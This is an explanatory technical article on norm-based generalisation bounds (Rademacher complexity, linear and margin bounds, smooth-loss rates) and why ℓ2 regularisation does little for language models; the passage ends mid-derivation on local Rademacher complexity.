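# Why norm-based generalisation bounds grow with weight norms, and when ℓ2 regularisation fails for language models

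## Background: from a bound on the generalisation gap to a penalty on the weights

A machine-learning model is a function with adjustable numbers, called weights. Training sets the weights so that the model does well on a finite set of examples, but the people training it usually care more about new ones. Generalisation theory studies the gap between the model's performance on the training examples and its performance on new ones. Norm-based bounds, a large family of theorems in this field, limit the gap by a quantity that grows with the size of the weights, which suggests keeping the weights small. The standard way to do this is ℓ2 regularisation, which adds a penalty for large weights to the training objective. The method is old and common, but it does very little for some language models.

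### Loss, gap and perplexity

Suppose that examples $(x,y)$ come independently from one fixed distribution, and that a loss function $\ell$ puts a number on how bad the prediction $f(x)$ is when the right answer is $y$. The expected loss of $f$ is its average over the whole distribution. The training loss is its average over the $n$ examples in hand:

$$L(f)=\mathbb{E}\,[\ell(f(x),y)],\qquad \hat L(f)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \ell(f(x_i),y_i).$$

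The generalisation gap is $L(f)-\hat L(f)$. Expected loss therefore equals training loss plus the gap, an identity that Hardt and Recht (2021) call "tautological, yet important" in *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions*. This means that a method that shrinks the gap still increases the expected loss if it raises the training loss by more. Nobody can compute the expected loss exactly, so practitioners estimate it with the held-out loss, the average loss on data kept out of training.

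A language model predicts the next token (a word or a piece of a word) from the tokens before it. It gives every token in its vocabulary a score, and the softmax function turns the scores $v$ into probabilities, $p_k=e^{v_k}/\sum_j e^{v_j}$. The cross-entropy loss is $-\ln p_y$, measured in nats, where $y$ is the token that came next. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so lower is better. If a model assigns probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4 to the correct tokens of a four-token text, the losses are 0.69, 1.39, 2.08 and 1.39 nats. The average is 1.39 and the perplexity is 4, the same as for a model that always spreads its probability evenly over four tokens, including the correct one. A difference in loss corresponds to a ratio of perplexities. For example, a training loss of 4.0 and a held-out loss of 4.5 correspond to perplexities of about 55 and 90.

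An LSTM (long short-term memory network) is a recurrent network, which processes a text one token at a time, applying the same weight matrices at every step and carrying forward a vector of stored information. A transformer uses attention instead of this running memory. Attention takes a weighted average of the available tokens' vectors, with the averaging weights given by a softmax over similarity scores.

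Dropout, the alternative to ℓ2 regularisation considered here, works on activations, the intermediate values inside a network. At each training step it sets each activation in a layer to zero with probability $q$ and multiplies the rest by $1/(1-q)$, which keeps each activation's expected value unchanged. With $q=0.4$, on average two in five activations are set to zero, and the rest are scaled up by two thirds. At test time, no activations are dropped or rescaled.

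### The size of a weight matrix

A weight norm is a single number that measures the size of a weight vector or matrix. For a vector $w$, the ℓ2 norm $\|w\|_2$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries, and the ℓ1 norm is the sum of their absolute values. For a matrix, the spectral norm is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. The Frobenius norm is the ℓ2 norm of the matrix written out as one long vector. The (2,1) norm is the sum of the ℓ2 norms of the columns.

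The spectral, Frobenius and (2,1) norms of a matrix can differ enormously. For the 1,000 × 1,000 identity matrix, they are 1, about 32 and 1,000 respectively. An ℓ2 penalty acts on the Frobenius norm. A small Frobenius norm guarantees a small spectral norm, because the spectral norm is never the larger of the two. But a theorem stated in one norm may not explain the effect of a penalty on another well.

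### Slopes, curvature and margins

The bounds also depend on the shape of the loss. A loss is Lipschitz if its slope never exceeds a fixed number $\rho$ in size, so the loss changes by at most $\rho$ times the change in the model's output. A loss is smooth if its slope changes at no more than a fixed rate $H$. Neither property implies the other. The hinge loss $\max(0,1-yf(x))$, which support vector machines use with labels $y=\pm1$, is Lipschitz because its slope is at most 1 in size, but it is not smooth because it has a corner. The squared loss $(f(x)-y)^2$ is smooth with $H=2$, but it is not Lipschitz because its slope grows without limit.

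Cross-entropy has both properties. Its gradient with respect to the scores is $p-e_y$, where $p$ is the vector of predicted probabilities and $e_y$ has a 1 at the correct token and zeros elsewhere. The gradient's length is at most $\sqrt2\,(1-p_y)$, so the loss is Lipschitz with $\rho=\sqrt2$, and the gradient shrinks as the model becomes confident of the right answer. The loss Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives with respect to the scores, is $\mathrm{diag}(p)-pp^\top$, which is also the derivative of the softmax. A lot of earlier work had assumed that the spectral norm of this matrix could be as large as 1, but Nair (2025) proved in *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz* that it is at most 1/2. So $H=1/2$ for any vocabulary size.

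Cross-entropy has no upper bound, because it grows without limit as the probability a model gives the true token approaches zero. Theorems that assume a bounded loss therefore don't apply to it. Theorists commonly get round this by capping the loss at a fixed value.

In classification, the margin is the score of the correct class minus the highest other score. With two classes labelled $\pm1$ and a single output, it is usually defined as $yf(x)$. Hardt and Recht stress that a margin is meaningful only relative to a norm. Doubling the weights of a linear classifier doubles every margin without changing any predictions. Margin bounds for linear models therefore contain the ratio of norm to margin.

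### Why the bound has to cover every function at once

The gap is easy to bound for a single function chosen before anyone looks at the data. The training loss is then an average of $n$ independent numbers, each with mean equal to the expected loss. If the loss lies between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality bounds the gap by $\sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)/2n}$ with probability at least $1-\delta$. For 10,000 examples and 95% confidence, this bound is about 0.012.

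Hoeffding's inequality holds for each function separately, but it fails for the function that training returns, because training picks that function after seeing the data and for its low training loss. Suppose ten examples have labels set by fair coin flips, and a class of functions can produce all 1,024 possible sequences of ten labels. Some function in the class will then match all ten labels, whatever they are, so its training error is zero even though its expected error is 50%.

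The solution is a bound that holds simultaneously for every function in the class, because it then holds for the chosen function, however it was chosen. For a finite class $\mathcal F$, summing the failure probabilities over all functions shows that the gap is at most of order $\sqrt{(\ln|\mathcal F|+\ln(1/\delta))/n}$. A network with real-valued weights belongs to an infinite class, so the bound needs a measure of the class's richness other than the number of functions.

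Rademacher complexity is such a measure, and it is the coin-flip experiment turned into a definition. Draw random signs $\sigma_1,\dots,\sigma_n$, each $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and ask how well the best function in the class can match them on the data, on average:

$$R_n(\mathcal F)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sup_{f\in\mathcal F}\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\sigma_i f(x_i)\right].$$

A class with a single function scores 0. A class of $\pm1$-valued functions that can reproduce any pattern of signs scores 1, the maximum for such functions.

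The basic theorem comes from Bartlett and Mendelson (2002), in *Rademacher and Gaussian Complexities*. Their definition carries an extra factor of 2 and an absolute value, so constants vary from paper to paper. The version that Kakade, Sridharan and Tewari, in *On the Complexity of Linear Prediction*, use is the simplest to read. If the loss is Lipschitz with constant $\rho$ and lies between 0 and $c$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$, for all $f\in\mathcal F$ at once,

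$$L(f)\;\le\;\hat L(f)+2\rho\,R_n(\mathcal F)+c\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

Each term in the bound comes from a step in the proof. Replacing one training example changes the largest gap in the class by at most $c/n$, so McDiarmid's inequality keeps that gap close to its mean, and the last term bounds the deviation. To bound the mean, the proof replaces the unknown expected loss with the average loss on a second, imaginary sample of $n$ examples. Swapping the $i$-th real example with the $i$-th imaginary one leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so each difference of losses can be multiplied by a random sign without changing the mean. Separating the two samples again gives twice the Rademacher complexity of the losses, hence the factor of 2. Finally, an inequality of Ledoux and Talagrand bounds the complexity of the losses by $\rho$ times that of the functions themselves.

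With $\rho=c=1$, a complexity of 0.1 and the 10,000 examples from before, the theorem bounds the gap at about 0.21, nearly all of it from the complexity term. With a complexity of 1, the bound is above 2, even though the loss cannot exceed 1. Such a bound is called vacuous because it is true but too large to rule anything out.

Language modelling fits the theorem's assumptions poorly in two ways. Neighbouring tokens in a text are far from independent, so it is unclear what should count as one of the $n$ examples. The theorem also applies to functions with one output, whereas a language model has an output for every token in its vocabulary. Bartlett and Mendelson prove a version for several outputs, using a close relative of Rademacher complexity, but it adds up the complexities of the separate outputs, which makes the bound large for a vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens.

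Weights enter the theorem only through the Rademacher complexity, which depends on scale. Multiplying every function in a class by 2 doubles the complexity of the class. Limiting a model's weights limits how large its outputs can be on given data, and so how well it can match random signs.

### Penalty, constraint and decay

There are two ways to write ℓ2 regularisation as an optimisation problem. The penalty form adds a multiple of the sum of squared weights to the training loss, and the constraint form forbids weights beyond a limit $B$:

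$$\min_w\ \hat L(w)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\|w\|_2^2\qquad\text{or}\qquad \min_{w:\ \|w\|_2\le B}\ \hat L(w).$$

Generalisation bounds fit the constraint form because the constraint defines a class of functions, but practitioners nearly always use the penalty. If $\hat w$ solves the penalised problem, it also solves the constrained problem with $B=\|\hat w\|_2$, since any $w$ with a norm no larger and a lower training loss would also have a lower penalised objective. Conversely, a suitable $\lambda$ exists for each positive $B$ when the training loss is convex, as it is for linear models with the usual losses, but this is not guaranteed for deep networks.

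The theorem requires $B$ to be fixed in advance, but the norm of $\hat w$ is known only after training. Theorists handle this by applying the bound to a series of limits, say $B=1,2,4,8$ and so on, and dividing the allowed failure probability $\delta$ among them. This adds a small logarithmic term to the bound, and the measured norm of a trained model can then validly be used in it.

Weight decay shrinks all weights by a small fraction at each training step. Under plain gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ it is the same thing as the ℓ2 penalty, because the gradient of $\frac{\lambda}{2}\|w\|_2^2$ is $\lambda w$:

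$$w-\eta\big(\nabla\hat L(w)+\lambda w\big)=(1-\eta\lambda)\,w-\eta\nabla\hat L(w).$$

With $\eta=0.1$ and $\lambda=0.01$, each step removes a thousandth of every weight before the ordinary update. This fraction is $\eta\lambda$, so changing the learning rate $\eta$ changes the decay even if $\lambda$ stays the same. Because ℓ2 regularisation and weight decay are equivalent for plain gradient descent, many software libraries treat the names as synonyms. This is a mistake for Adam, an optimiser that rescales each weight's gradient by its recent size. Loshchilov and Hutter (2017) proved in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization* that no choice of $\lambda$ makes the two agree for optimisers that rescale the gradients of different weights unequally.

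### The puzzle, and three claims inside it

Wei, Kakade and Ma (2020) write in *The Implicit and Explicit Regularization Effects of Dropout* that earlier bounds for linear models with cross-entropy loss contain a term that scales with some power of $\|W\|/\sqrt n$, where $W$ is the weight matrix. That scaling, they write, suggests ℓ2 regularisation, "which does not work for language modeling". Kakade also co-wrote one of the earlier papers they cite for these bounds. "Does not work" is a little strong, since a tuned ℓ2 penalty lowered an LSTM's validation perplexity on a small news corpus from 122 to 112, though dropout lowered it to 74.

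The argument from "the bound grows with the norm" to "penalise the norm" relies on three claims, each with a different kind of evidence.

The complexity of a class of functions grows with its norm limit. This is a claim about sets of functions, so it can be proved without training a model. The rate of growth and the relevant norm depend on the kind of model and the loss.

An upper bound cannot establish that the generalisation gap of trained models grows with their norm. The bound holds for every function in the class, including terrible ones that no training procedure would return, so the real gaps may lie far below it and in any order. Two networks with Frobenius norms of 10 and 100 could have identical gaps, or the network with the smaller norm could have the larger gap, without violating any theorem. Testing whether the gap grows with the norm requires training many models and measuring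 both.

Even if a smaller norm always meant a smaller generalisation gap, penalising the norm would not necessarily lower held-out loss. The penalty pulls the solution away from the minimum of the training loss, so the training loss rises, and the expected loss falls only if the gap shrinks by more than that. The penalty can also fail outside language modelling. Hardt and Recht reproduce results for an image classifier with about 1.6 million weights and 50,000 training images, which fitted its training set perfectly with and without the penalty. Removing the penalty lowered test accuracy from 86.03% to 85.75%, but when training also used randomly cropped copies of the images, removing it raised accuracy from 89.05% to 89.31%.

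## Linear predictors: why the bound is proportional to the weight norm

A linear predictor computes $\langle w,x\rangle=\sum_j w_jx_j$, a weighted sum of the entries of its input. Logistic regression and support vector machines are linear, and the last layer of most neural networks is linear in the output of the earlier layers. The Rademacher complexity of linear predictors with weight norm at most $W$ can be calculated almost exactly, and it is proportional to $W$.

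### The Euclidean case

Suppose that every input has an ℓ2 norm of at most $X$, and let the class contain all predictors with $\|w\|_2\le W$. Sutherland (2025), in *Rademacher Complexity*, a chapter of lecture notes, derives the bound in a few lines. A predictor matches the random signs $\sigma_1,\dots,\sigma_n$ well if it makes this quantity large:

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\sigma_i\langle w,x_i\rangle=\langle w,\theta\rangle,\qquad \theta=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\sigma_i x_i.$$

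The vector $\theta$ is the signed average of the inputs. Among all weight vectors of length at most $W$, the one with the largest inner product with $\theta$ points in the direction of $\theta$ and has length exactly $W$. The best match is therefore $W\|\theta\|_2$, and averaging over the signs and the data gives

$$R_n=W\;\mathbb{E}\|\theta\|_2.$$

What remains is the average length of $\theta$. Its squared length is $\frac1{n^2}\sum_{i,j}\sigma_i\sigma_j\langle x_i,x_j\rangle$. For $i\ne j$ the product $\sigma_i\sigma_j$ is $+1$ and $-1$ equally often, so those terms average to zero and leave $\frac1{n^2}\sum_i\|x_i\|_2^2$, which is at most $X^2/n$. A mean never exceeds the square root of the mean square, so $\mathbb{E}\|\theta\|_2\le X/\sqrt n$ and

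$$R_n\le\frac{XW}{\sqrt n}.$$

The calculation is the same as for a random walk. A walk of 10,000 steps of length 1, each forwards or backwards at random, ends roughly 100 from its starting point, so the average of the steps has a length of about 0.01. With $X=1$, $W=10$ and $n=10{,}000$, the complexity is therefore at most $10 \times 0.01 = 0.1$. Doubling $W$ doubles the bound to 0.2, and it takes 40,000 examples to bring it back to 0.1. The bound does not depend on the number of weights, so it is the same for a predictor with a million weights as for one with ten if $X$ and $W$ are the same.

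### Why no better analysis removes the norm

$W$ came out of the expectation in an equation, before any inequality entered. Multiplying the limit by 10 therefore multiplies the complexity by exactly 10, whatever the data. The only inequality concerns the average length of $\theta$, and it loses little. Awasthi, Frank and Mohri (2020), in *On the Rademacher Complexity of Linear Hypothesis Sets*, prove a matching lower bound. When all inputs have ℓ2 norm $X$, the two bounds together are

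$$\frac{XW}{\sqrt{2n}}\;\le\;R_n\;\le\;\frac{XW}{\sqrt n}.$$

In the example, the complexity is between 0.071 and 0.1. It is 0.1 when the inputs are orthogonal, because $\theta$ then has length $X/\sqrt n$ for every choice of signs.

Any bound on the generalisation gap that covers the whole class must depend on $W$, even if it doesn't use Rademacher complexity. Take the hinge loss, $\max(0,1-y\langle w,x\rangle)$, and suppose that $XW\le1$, so the loss is $1-y\langle w,x\rangle$ on every example. The gap of a predictor $w$ is then its inner product with the vector $\frac1n\sum_i y_ix_i-\mathbb{E}[yx]$, and the largest gap in the class is $W$ times the length of that vector. If the labels are fair coin flips and the inputs have norm $X$, the root-mean-square length is exactly $X/\sqrt n$. The largest gap is therefore typically about $XW/\sqrt n$, half the complexity term $2R_n$.

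With coin-flip labels, training returns the worst predictor in the class, the one with the largest generalisation gap. Because $\mathbb{E}[yx]$ is zero, this predictor's weight vector points along $\frac1n\sum_i y_ix_i$, and the same vector minimises the training loss. The norm bound is then a fair description of real overfitting, because the labels contain only noise. When the labels depend on the inputs, the trained predictor may be much better than the worst one.

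### The general theorem

Kakade and colleagues extend the result from the ℓ2 norm to many other measures of size. Choose any norm $\|x\|$ for the inputs. Its dual norm, $\|w\|_*$, is the largest value of $\langle w,x\rangle$ over inputs with $\|x\|\le1$. The ℓ2 norm is its own dual. Now measure the weights by a function $F(w)$ that curves upwards at least as fast as a fixed quadratic. Formally, $F$ is $\sigma$-strongly convex if, for all $u$ and $v$ and all $\alpha$ between 0 and 1,

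$$F(\alpha u+(1-\alpha)v)\le\alpha F(u)+(1-\alpha)F(v)-\frac{\sigma}{2}\alpha(1-\alpha)\|u-v\|_*^2.$$

Here $\sigma$ without a subscript is a constant that measures curvature, and $\sigma_i$ with a subscript is still a random sign. If the minimum of $F$ is 0, every input satisfies $\|x\|\le X$, and the class contains all $w$ with $F(w)\le W^2$, then

$$R_n\le XW\sqrt{\frac{2}{\sigma n}}.$$

The squared ℓ2 norm is 2-strongly convex, so $F(w)=\|w\|_2^2$ gives $XW/\sqrt n$ again.

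The proof needs a way to separate $w$ from the random vector $\theta$. The Fenchel–Young inequality does this with the help of the conjugate function $F^*(\theta)=\sup_w[\langle w,\theta\rangle-F(w)]$. It follows directly from that definition that $\langle w,\theta\rangle\le F(w)+F^*(\theta)$. Apply this to $t\theta$ instead of $\theta$, where $t$ is a positive number to be chosen later (the paper calls it $\lambda$, but it has nothing to do with a penalty), and divide by $t$. Since $F(w)\le W^2$ throughout the class,

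$$\sup_w\langle w,\theta\rangle\le\frac{W^2}{t}+\frac{F^*(t\theta)}{t}.$$

The right-hand side no longer contains $w$. A growth lemma then limits the average of $F^*(t\theta)$. Because $F$ curves strongly, its conjugate can curve only gently:

$$F^*(a+b)\le F^*(a)+\langle\nabla F^*(a),b\rangle+\frac{1}{2\sigma}\|b\|^2.$$

Build up $t\theta$ one example at a time, adding $b=t\sigma_ix_i/n$ at step $i$. The sign $\sigma_i$ is independent of everything added before it, so the middle term averages to zero. The last term is at most $t^2X^2/(2\sigma n^2)$. The process starts from $F^*(0)$, which is 0 because the minimum of $F$ is 0, so after $n$ steps the average of $F^*(t\theta)$ is at most $t^2X^2/(2\sigma n)$. Hence

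$$R_n\le\frac{W^2}{t}+\frac{tX^2}{2\sigma n}.$$

The first term falls as $t$ grows and the second rises. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, at $t=\frac{W}{X}\sqrt{2\sigma n}$, and its minimum value is $XW\sqrt{2/(\sigma n)}$. In the running example, $t$ is 2,000 and each term is 0.05, so the sum is 0.1, as before.

### The ℓ1 version

The ℓ1 norm is the usual choice for someone who expects only a few inputs to matter. A limit $\|w\|_1\le W_1$ on the weights goes with a limit $X$ on the largest entry of each input. The ℓ1 norm is not strongly convex, so Kakade and colleagues use an entropy instead. For $d$ nonnegative weights that add up to $W_1$, define

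$$F(w)=\sum_{j=1}^d\frac{w_j}{W_1}\ln\frac{d\,w_j}{W_1}.$$

This function is 0 when the weights are all equal and reaches its maximum, $\ln d$, when one weight has the whole total. It is $1/W_1^2$-strongly convex with respect to the ℓ1 norm, so the theorem gives a complexity of at most $XW_1\sqrt{2\ln d/n}$. To allow negative weights, add a negated copy of every input entry. This doubles $d$, and the bound becomes

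$$R_n\le XW_1\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2d)}{n}}.$$

The bound now depends on the number of weights, but only logarithmically. Awasthi and colleagues show with an example that the logarithm is necessary. Suppose the data have $2^n$ features, each equal to $+1$ or $-1$, and every possible pattern of signs on the $n$ examples appears as one of the features. Whatever the random signs are, one feature matches them exactly, so the complexity is $W_1$ however large $n$ is.

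Whether the ℓ1 or the ℓ2 bound is smaller depends on the predictor. Suppose each of 10,000 examples has 10,000 features, all $+1$ or $-1$, so every input has an ℓ2 norm of 100 and a largest absolute entry of 1. A weight vector with a single nonzero entry, equal to 1, has ℓ1 and ℓ2 norms of 1, which gives an ℓ2 bound on the complexity of 1 and an ℓ1 bound of 0.045. If all 10,000 weights are 0.01, the ℓ2 norm is still 1 but the ℓ1 norm is 100, so the ℓ2 bound stays at 1 and the ℓ1 bound rises to 4.5.

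### From complexity to expected loss

Combining the Euclidean complexity with the basic Rademacher theorem gives a bound on the expected loss. For a Lipschitz loss with constant $\rho$, Kakade and colleagues obtain, with probability at least $1-\delta$ and for all $\|w\|_2\le W$ at once,

$$L(w)\le\hat L(w)+\frac{2\rho XW}{\sqrt n}+\rho XW\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

The norm limit also multiplies the confidence term, because larger weights allow larger outputs and so a wider range of losses. The logistic loss, $\ln(1+e^{-y\langle w,x\rangle})$, is cross-entropy for two classes. Its Lipschitz constant is 1, and it varies by exactly $XW$ when the outputs range from $-XW$ to $XW$.

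In the example, at 95% confidence, the two terms are 0.20 and 0.12, so the gap is at most 0.32 nats. A predictor whose weights are all zero has a logistic loss of $\ln2$, about 0.69. Once $W$ passes 21.5, the bound on the gap exceeds this loss, so even a training loss of zero would not guarantee that the predictor does better than zero weights on new data.

### Margins: only the ratio counts

The classification error is the share of examples that a predictor gets wrong. It is not Lipschitz, because it jumps from 0 to 1 as the margin $y\langle w,x\rangle$ crosses zero. The proof of the margin bound replaces the jump with a ramp that equals 1 for margins of zero or less, falls in a straight line to 0 at margin $\gamma$, and stays there. The ramp has slope $1/\gamma$, so the complexity term becomes $2XW/(\gamma\sqrt n)$. To let the user choose $\gamma$ after training, the proof applies the theorem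 at $\gamma=XW,\,XW/2,\,XW/4$ and so on, and rounds the user's $\gamma$ down to the next value in the series. The rounding at most doubles the complexity term. With $K_\gamma(w)$ for the share of training examples with a margin below $\gamma$, the result is

$$\Pr[y\langle w,x\rangle\le0]\;\le\;K_\gamma(w)+\frac{4XW}{\gamma\sqrt n}+\sqrt{\frac{\ln\log_2(4XW/\gamma)}{n}}+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

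For $X=1$, $n=10{,}000$ and $W/\gamma=10$, the last three terms add up to about 0.43. For $W/\gamma=2$ they add up to about 0.10.

The margin bound depends on the norm only through the ratio $W/\gamma$, so a large norm need not mean a large bound. If some linear predictor classifies every training example correctly, logistic regression can lower the training loss further just by scaling up $w$. This worsens the bound on the expected logistic loss but leaves the margin bound unchanged. A support vector machine fixes the scale by minimising the norm subject to margins of at least 1, with a penalty for examples that fall short. A small norm then means a large ratio of margin to norm. Without a fixed scale for the margins, the norm alone gives no information about classification error.

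Theorists have now settled how the error bound depends on this ratio, up to constant factors. Larsen and Schalburg (2025), in *Tight Generalization Bounds for Large-Margin Halfspaces*, completed a line of work that Bartlett and Shawe-Taylor began in 1999. Rescale the weights to length 1 and the inputs to length at most 1, so that $\gamma$ now stands for the old $\gamma/(XW)$, and let $K$ be the share of training examples with a margin of at most $\gamma$. They prove that the classification error is at most $K$ plus a constant times

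$$\sqrt{K\left(\frac{\ln(e/K)}{\gamma^2n}+\frac{\ln(e/\delta)}{n}\right)}+\frac{\ln(e\gamma^2n)}{\gamma^2n}+\frac{\ln(e/\delta)}{n}.$$

If $K$ stays at, say, 10% as the data grow, the first term dominates and shrinks like $1/(\gamma\sqrt n)$, or $XW/(\gamma\sqrt n)$ in the original units. If $K$ is zero, the first term vanishes and the bound scales with the square of the norm-to-margin ratio divided by $n$. The section on smooth losses explains this faster rate. Grønlund and colleagues had already proved a lower bound of the same form in 2020. For a wide range of margins and values of $K$, they construct a distribution on which, with constant probability, some classifier's error is at least as large as the lower bound. Therefore, no general analysis of linear classifiers can remove the norm-to-margin ratio.

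The proof of the earlier upper bound by Grønlund and colleagues makes the role of the ratio easier to see. It projects weights and inputs at random into $k$ dimensions and rounds the projected weights to a grid. If $k$ is about $1/\gamma^2$ times a logarithm, this changes the output by less than $\gamma/2$ on nearly every example, which is too little to flip a prediction that had margin $\gamma$. The grid has about $e^{ck}$ relevant points for some constant $c$, so a classifier with a large margin is almost interchangeable with a member of a finite class. The logarithm of that class's size is roughly $(XW/\gamma)^2$ in the original units. The bound for finite classes grows with the square root of this logarithm, which gives $XW/(\gamma\sqrt n)$ up to logarithmic factors.

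### The same factor in online learning

In online learning, examples arrive one at a time, and the learner updates its weights after each. Its regret is its total loss minus the total loss of the best fixed predictor with $F(w)\le W^2$, chosen in hindsight. For convex losses with Lipschitz constant $\rho$, Kakade and colleagues show that a gradient-based update keeps the regret over $n$ examples below $\rho XW\sqrt{2n/\sigma}$ on any sequence, random or not. The average regret per example is therefore below $\rho XW\sqrt{2/(\sigma n)}$, which is $\rho$ times the bound on the complexity. The complexity term in the bound on expected loss is twice this size because symmetrisation in the Rademacher theorem adds a factor of 2.

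The two proofs also balance the same kinds of quantities. With learning rate $\eta$, the regret is at most $W^2/\eta + \eta n\rho^2X^2/(2\sigma)$. The first term accounts for the distance from the starting point to the best predictor, and the second for the $n$ steps.

But in the online bound, $W$ is the norm of the competitor, and the learner's own weights can have any norm. Hardt and Recht use a similar analysis to derive a guarantee for new data. They run stochastic gradient descent once through $n$ examples, starting from zero with no penalty or constraint on the weights, and average the weight vectors along the way. With a suitable learning rate, the expected loss of the averaged vector is on average at most $L(w_\star)+\rho X\|w_\star\|_2/\sqrt n$, where $w_\star$ is the predictor chosen for comparison. The norm in this guarantee measures how hard the problem is, because learning is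 easy if some predictor with small weights does well. The guarantee therefore gives no reason to push the trained weights towards zero.

### From the bound to a penalty

Structural risk minimisation is the classical way to turn a generalisation bound into a training method. It arranges the predictors in nested classes, minimises the training loss within each, and picks the class with the lowest sum of training loss and the bound on the generalisation gap. For linear predictors, the natural classes are balls of increasing radius $W$.

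The series of doubling limits from the background section extends the bound to a norm measured after training. The radii are $W_k=2^k$ for $k=0,1,2,\dots$, and the failure probabilities $\delta_k=6\delta/(\pi^2(k+1)^2)$ add up to $\delta$. In the running example, a measured norm of 10 falls in the ball of radius 16, where $\delta_4$ is about 0.0012. The gap is then at most 0.61, compared with 0.32 when $W=10$ is fixed in advance. Most of the increase comes from rounding 10 up to 16. If each radius is only 10% larger than the last, the bound falls to 0.46.

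For norms of 1 or more, the chosen radius is less than $2\|w\|_2$. Apart from a slowly growing logarithm, minimising the bound therefore amounts to minimising the norm-penalised training loss $\hat L(w)+C\|w\|_2$, where $C$ is proportional to $\rho X/\sqrt n$. ℓ2 regularisation penalises the squared norm instead, but for convex losses the two penalties produce the same set of solutions as their coefficients vary.

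In *Structural Risk Minimization for Character Recognition*, Guyon, Vapnik and colleagues tested the idea on handwritten digits. They matched an increasing series of limits on $\|w\|_2^2$ with a decreasing series of penalty coefficients, and described the result as equivalent to weight decay. Their linear classifier, trained on 600 images with the squared loss, had a test error of 12.7% with almost no penalty and 6.3% with the best coefficient, although the penalty raised the training error. They chose the coefficient using the same 600 test images, so the 6.3% may be slightly too low.

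For the squared loss, a penalty $\lambda\|w\|_2^2$ multiplies the weight along each principal direction of the inputs by $\mu_i/(\mu_i+\lambda)$, where $\mu_i$ is the mean squared size of the inputs along that direction. This barely changes the weights along directions in which the inputs vary a lot, but shrinks them towards zero where the inputs vary little and noise can easily determine the fit. The sum of these factors acts as an effective number of weights. At the best $\lambda$, it was about a third of the actual number.

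Guyon and colleagues also computed the sum of the training error and a capacity bound based on this effective number. The sum was lowest at the same coefficient as the test error, although they had to rescale the curve to fit it on the plot. This capacity measure depends on the inputs as well as the penalty, so the result only indirectly supports bounds based on the norm alone.

### Why a loose bound can pick the wrong norm

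A bound that rises too steeply with the norm has its minimum at the wrong norm, whereas one that is too high by a constant still has its minimum in the right place. For example, suppose the best predictor of norm $W$ has a training loss of $1/W$ and a true generalisation gap of $0.0025W$, but the theorem guarantees only that the gap is at most $0.04W$.

| Norm $W$ | Training loss | Bound on expected loss | True expected loss |
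|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.21 |
| 20 | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.10 |

The bound is smallest at a norm of 5, but the expected loss is smallest at a norm of 20, where it is less than half its value at a norm of 5. This happens even though the true generalisation gap in the example is exactly proportional to the norm.

*Nonuniform Learning* (Sutherland, 2024) separates estimation error from approximation error. Estimation error is the difference in expected loss between the trained predictor and the best one in the class, and approximation error is the difference between the best one in the class and the best possible predictor. A smaller norm limit $W$ lowers the bound on the estimation error, but it can raise the approximation error by an amount that depends on the unknown distribution. This is why practitioners tune the penalty coefficient on held-out data instead of taking it from a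 theorem.

When the inputs have equal norms, the upper and lower bounds fix the complexity to within a factor of $\sqrt2$, so a poor estimate of it cannot explain the excess steepness. Symmetrisation accounts for at most a factor of about 2 in the coin-flip example. Any larger discrepancy must come from replacing the trained predictor's gap with the largest gap of any predictor of the same norm. These two gaps coincide for coin-flip labels, but when the labels depend on the inputs they can differ greatly, by an amount that $X$, $W$ and $n$ do not determine.

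## Smooth losses: why the norm can enter squared and divided by n

The bound for linear predictors allows for even the worst predictor within the norm limit. If the loss is smooth, a bound can give less weight to predictors with a high training loss. In the best case, the norm term then shrinks from order $B/\sqrt n$ to order $B^2/n$, where $B$ is the limit on $\|w\|_2$ and the inputs have norm at most 1. Srebro, Sridharan and Tewari (2010) proved this in *Optimistic Rates for Learning with a Smooth Loss*, the other paper that Wei and colleagues cite for bounds that grow with the norm.

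### A small loss has a small slope

A smooth loss that is close to zero cannot be steep. Its slope changes only gradually, so a steep loss would fall below zero before it had room to level off, and losses are never negative. The exact statement is that a non-negative $H$-smooth function $f$ satisfies

$$|f'(t)|\le\sqrt{4Hf(t)}.$$

To prove it, move from $t$ to another point $r$. The slope on the way differs from $f'(t)$ by at most $H|r-t|$, so

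$$0\le f(r)\le f(t)+f'(t)(r-t)+H(r-t)^2.$$

The right-hand side is smallest at $r=t-f'(t)/(2H)$, where it equals $f(t)-f'(t)^2/(4H)$. This cannot be negative, which gives the lemma.

For the squared loss $(t-y)^2$, which has $H=2$, the slope has magnitude $2|t-y|$, below the lemma's upper bound of about $2.8|t-y|$. The hinge loss violates this bound because its slope still has magnitude 1 just before the corner, where the loss is almost zero.

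The lemma also limits the slope of the square root of the loss, because the derivative of $\sqrt f$ is $f'/(2\sqrt f)$, which is at most $\sqrt H$ in size. *Uniform Convergence with Square-Root Lipschitz Loss* (Zhou, Dai and colleagues, 2023) uses this limit to explain the form of the bounds that follow. Rademacher complexity limits the difference between expected loss and training loss when the loss is Lipschitz, and the difference between their square roots when the square root of the loss is Lipschitz.

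Srebro and colleagues start from a rough calculation. Let $L^*$ be the lowest expected loss in the class and $\hat w$ the predictor with the lowest training loss. For a Lipschitz loss, the expected loss of $\hat w$ exceeds $L^*$ by at most $2\rho R_n$ on average. Replace $\rho$ with the slope that the lemma allows at $\hat w$:

$$L(\hat w)\le L^*+4\sqrt{H\,L(\hat w)}\,R_n.$$

Solving for $L(\hat w)$ gives

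$$L(\hat w)\le L^*+4\sqrt{HL^*}\,R_n+16HR_n^2.$$

This is not yet a proof, because $\rho$ must bound the slope for every predictor in the class, including those with large losses and steep slopes.

### Restricting the class to predictors with low training loss

The missing step uses local Rademacher complexity, which is the complexity of only those functions in a class that have a small error. Bartlett, Bousquet and Mendelson (2005) explain in *Local Rademacher Complexities* that the complexity of the whole class cannot give a rate better than $1/\sqrt n$, because it does not take into account that training tends to pick functions with small errors.

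Srebro and colleagues keep only the predictors whose training loss is at most $r$. They prove that the complexity of these predictors' losses is at most

$$21\sqrt{6Hr}\,\ln^{3/2}(64n)\,R_n.$$

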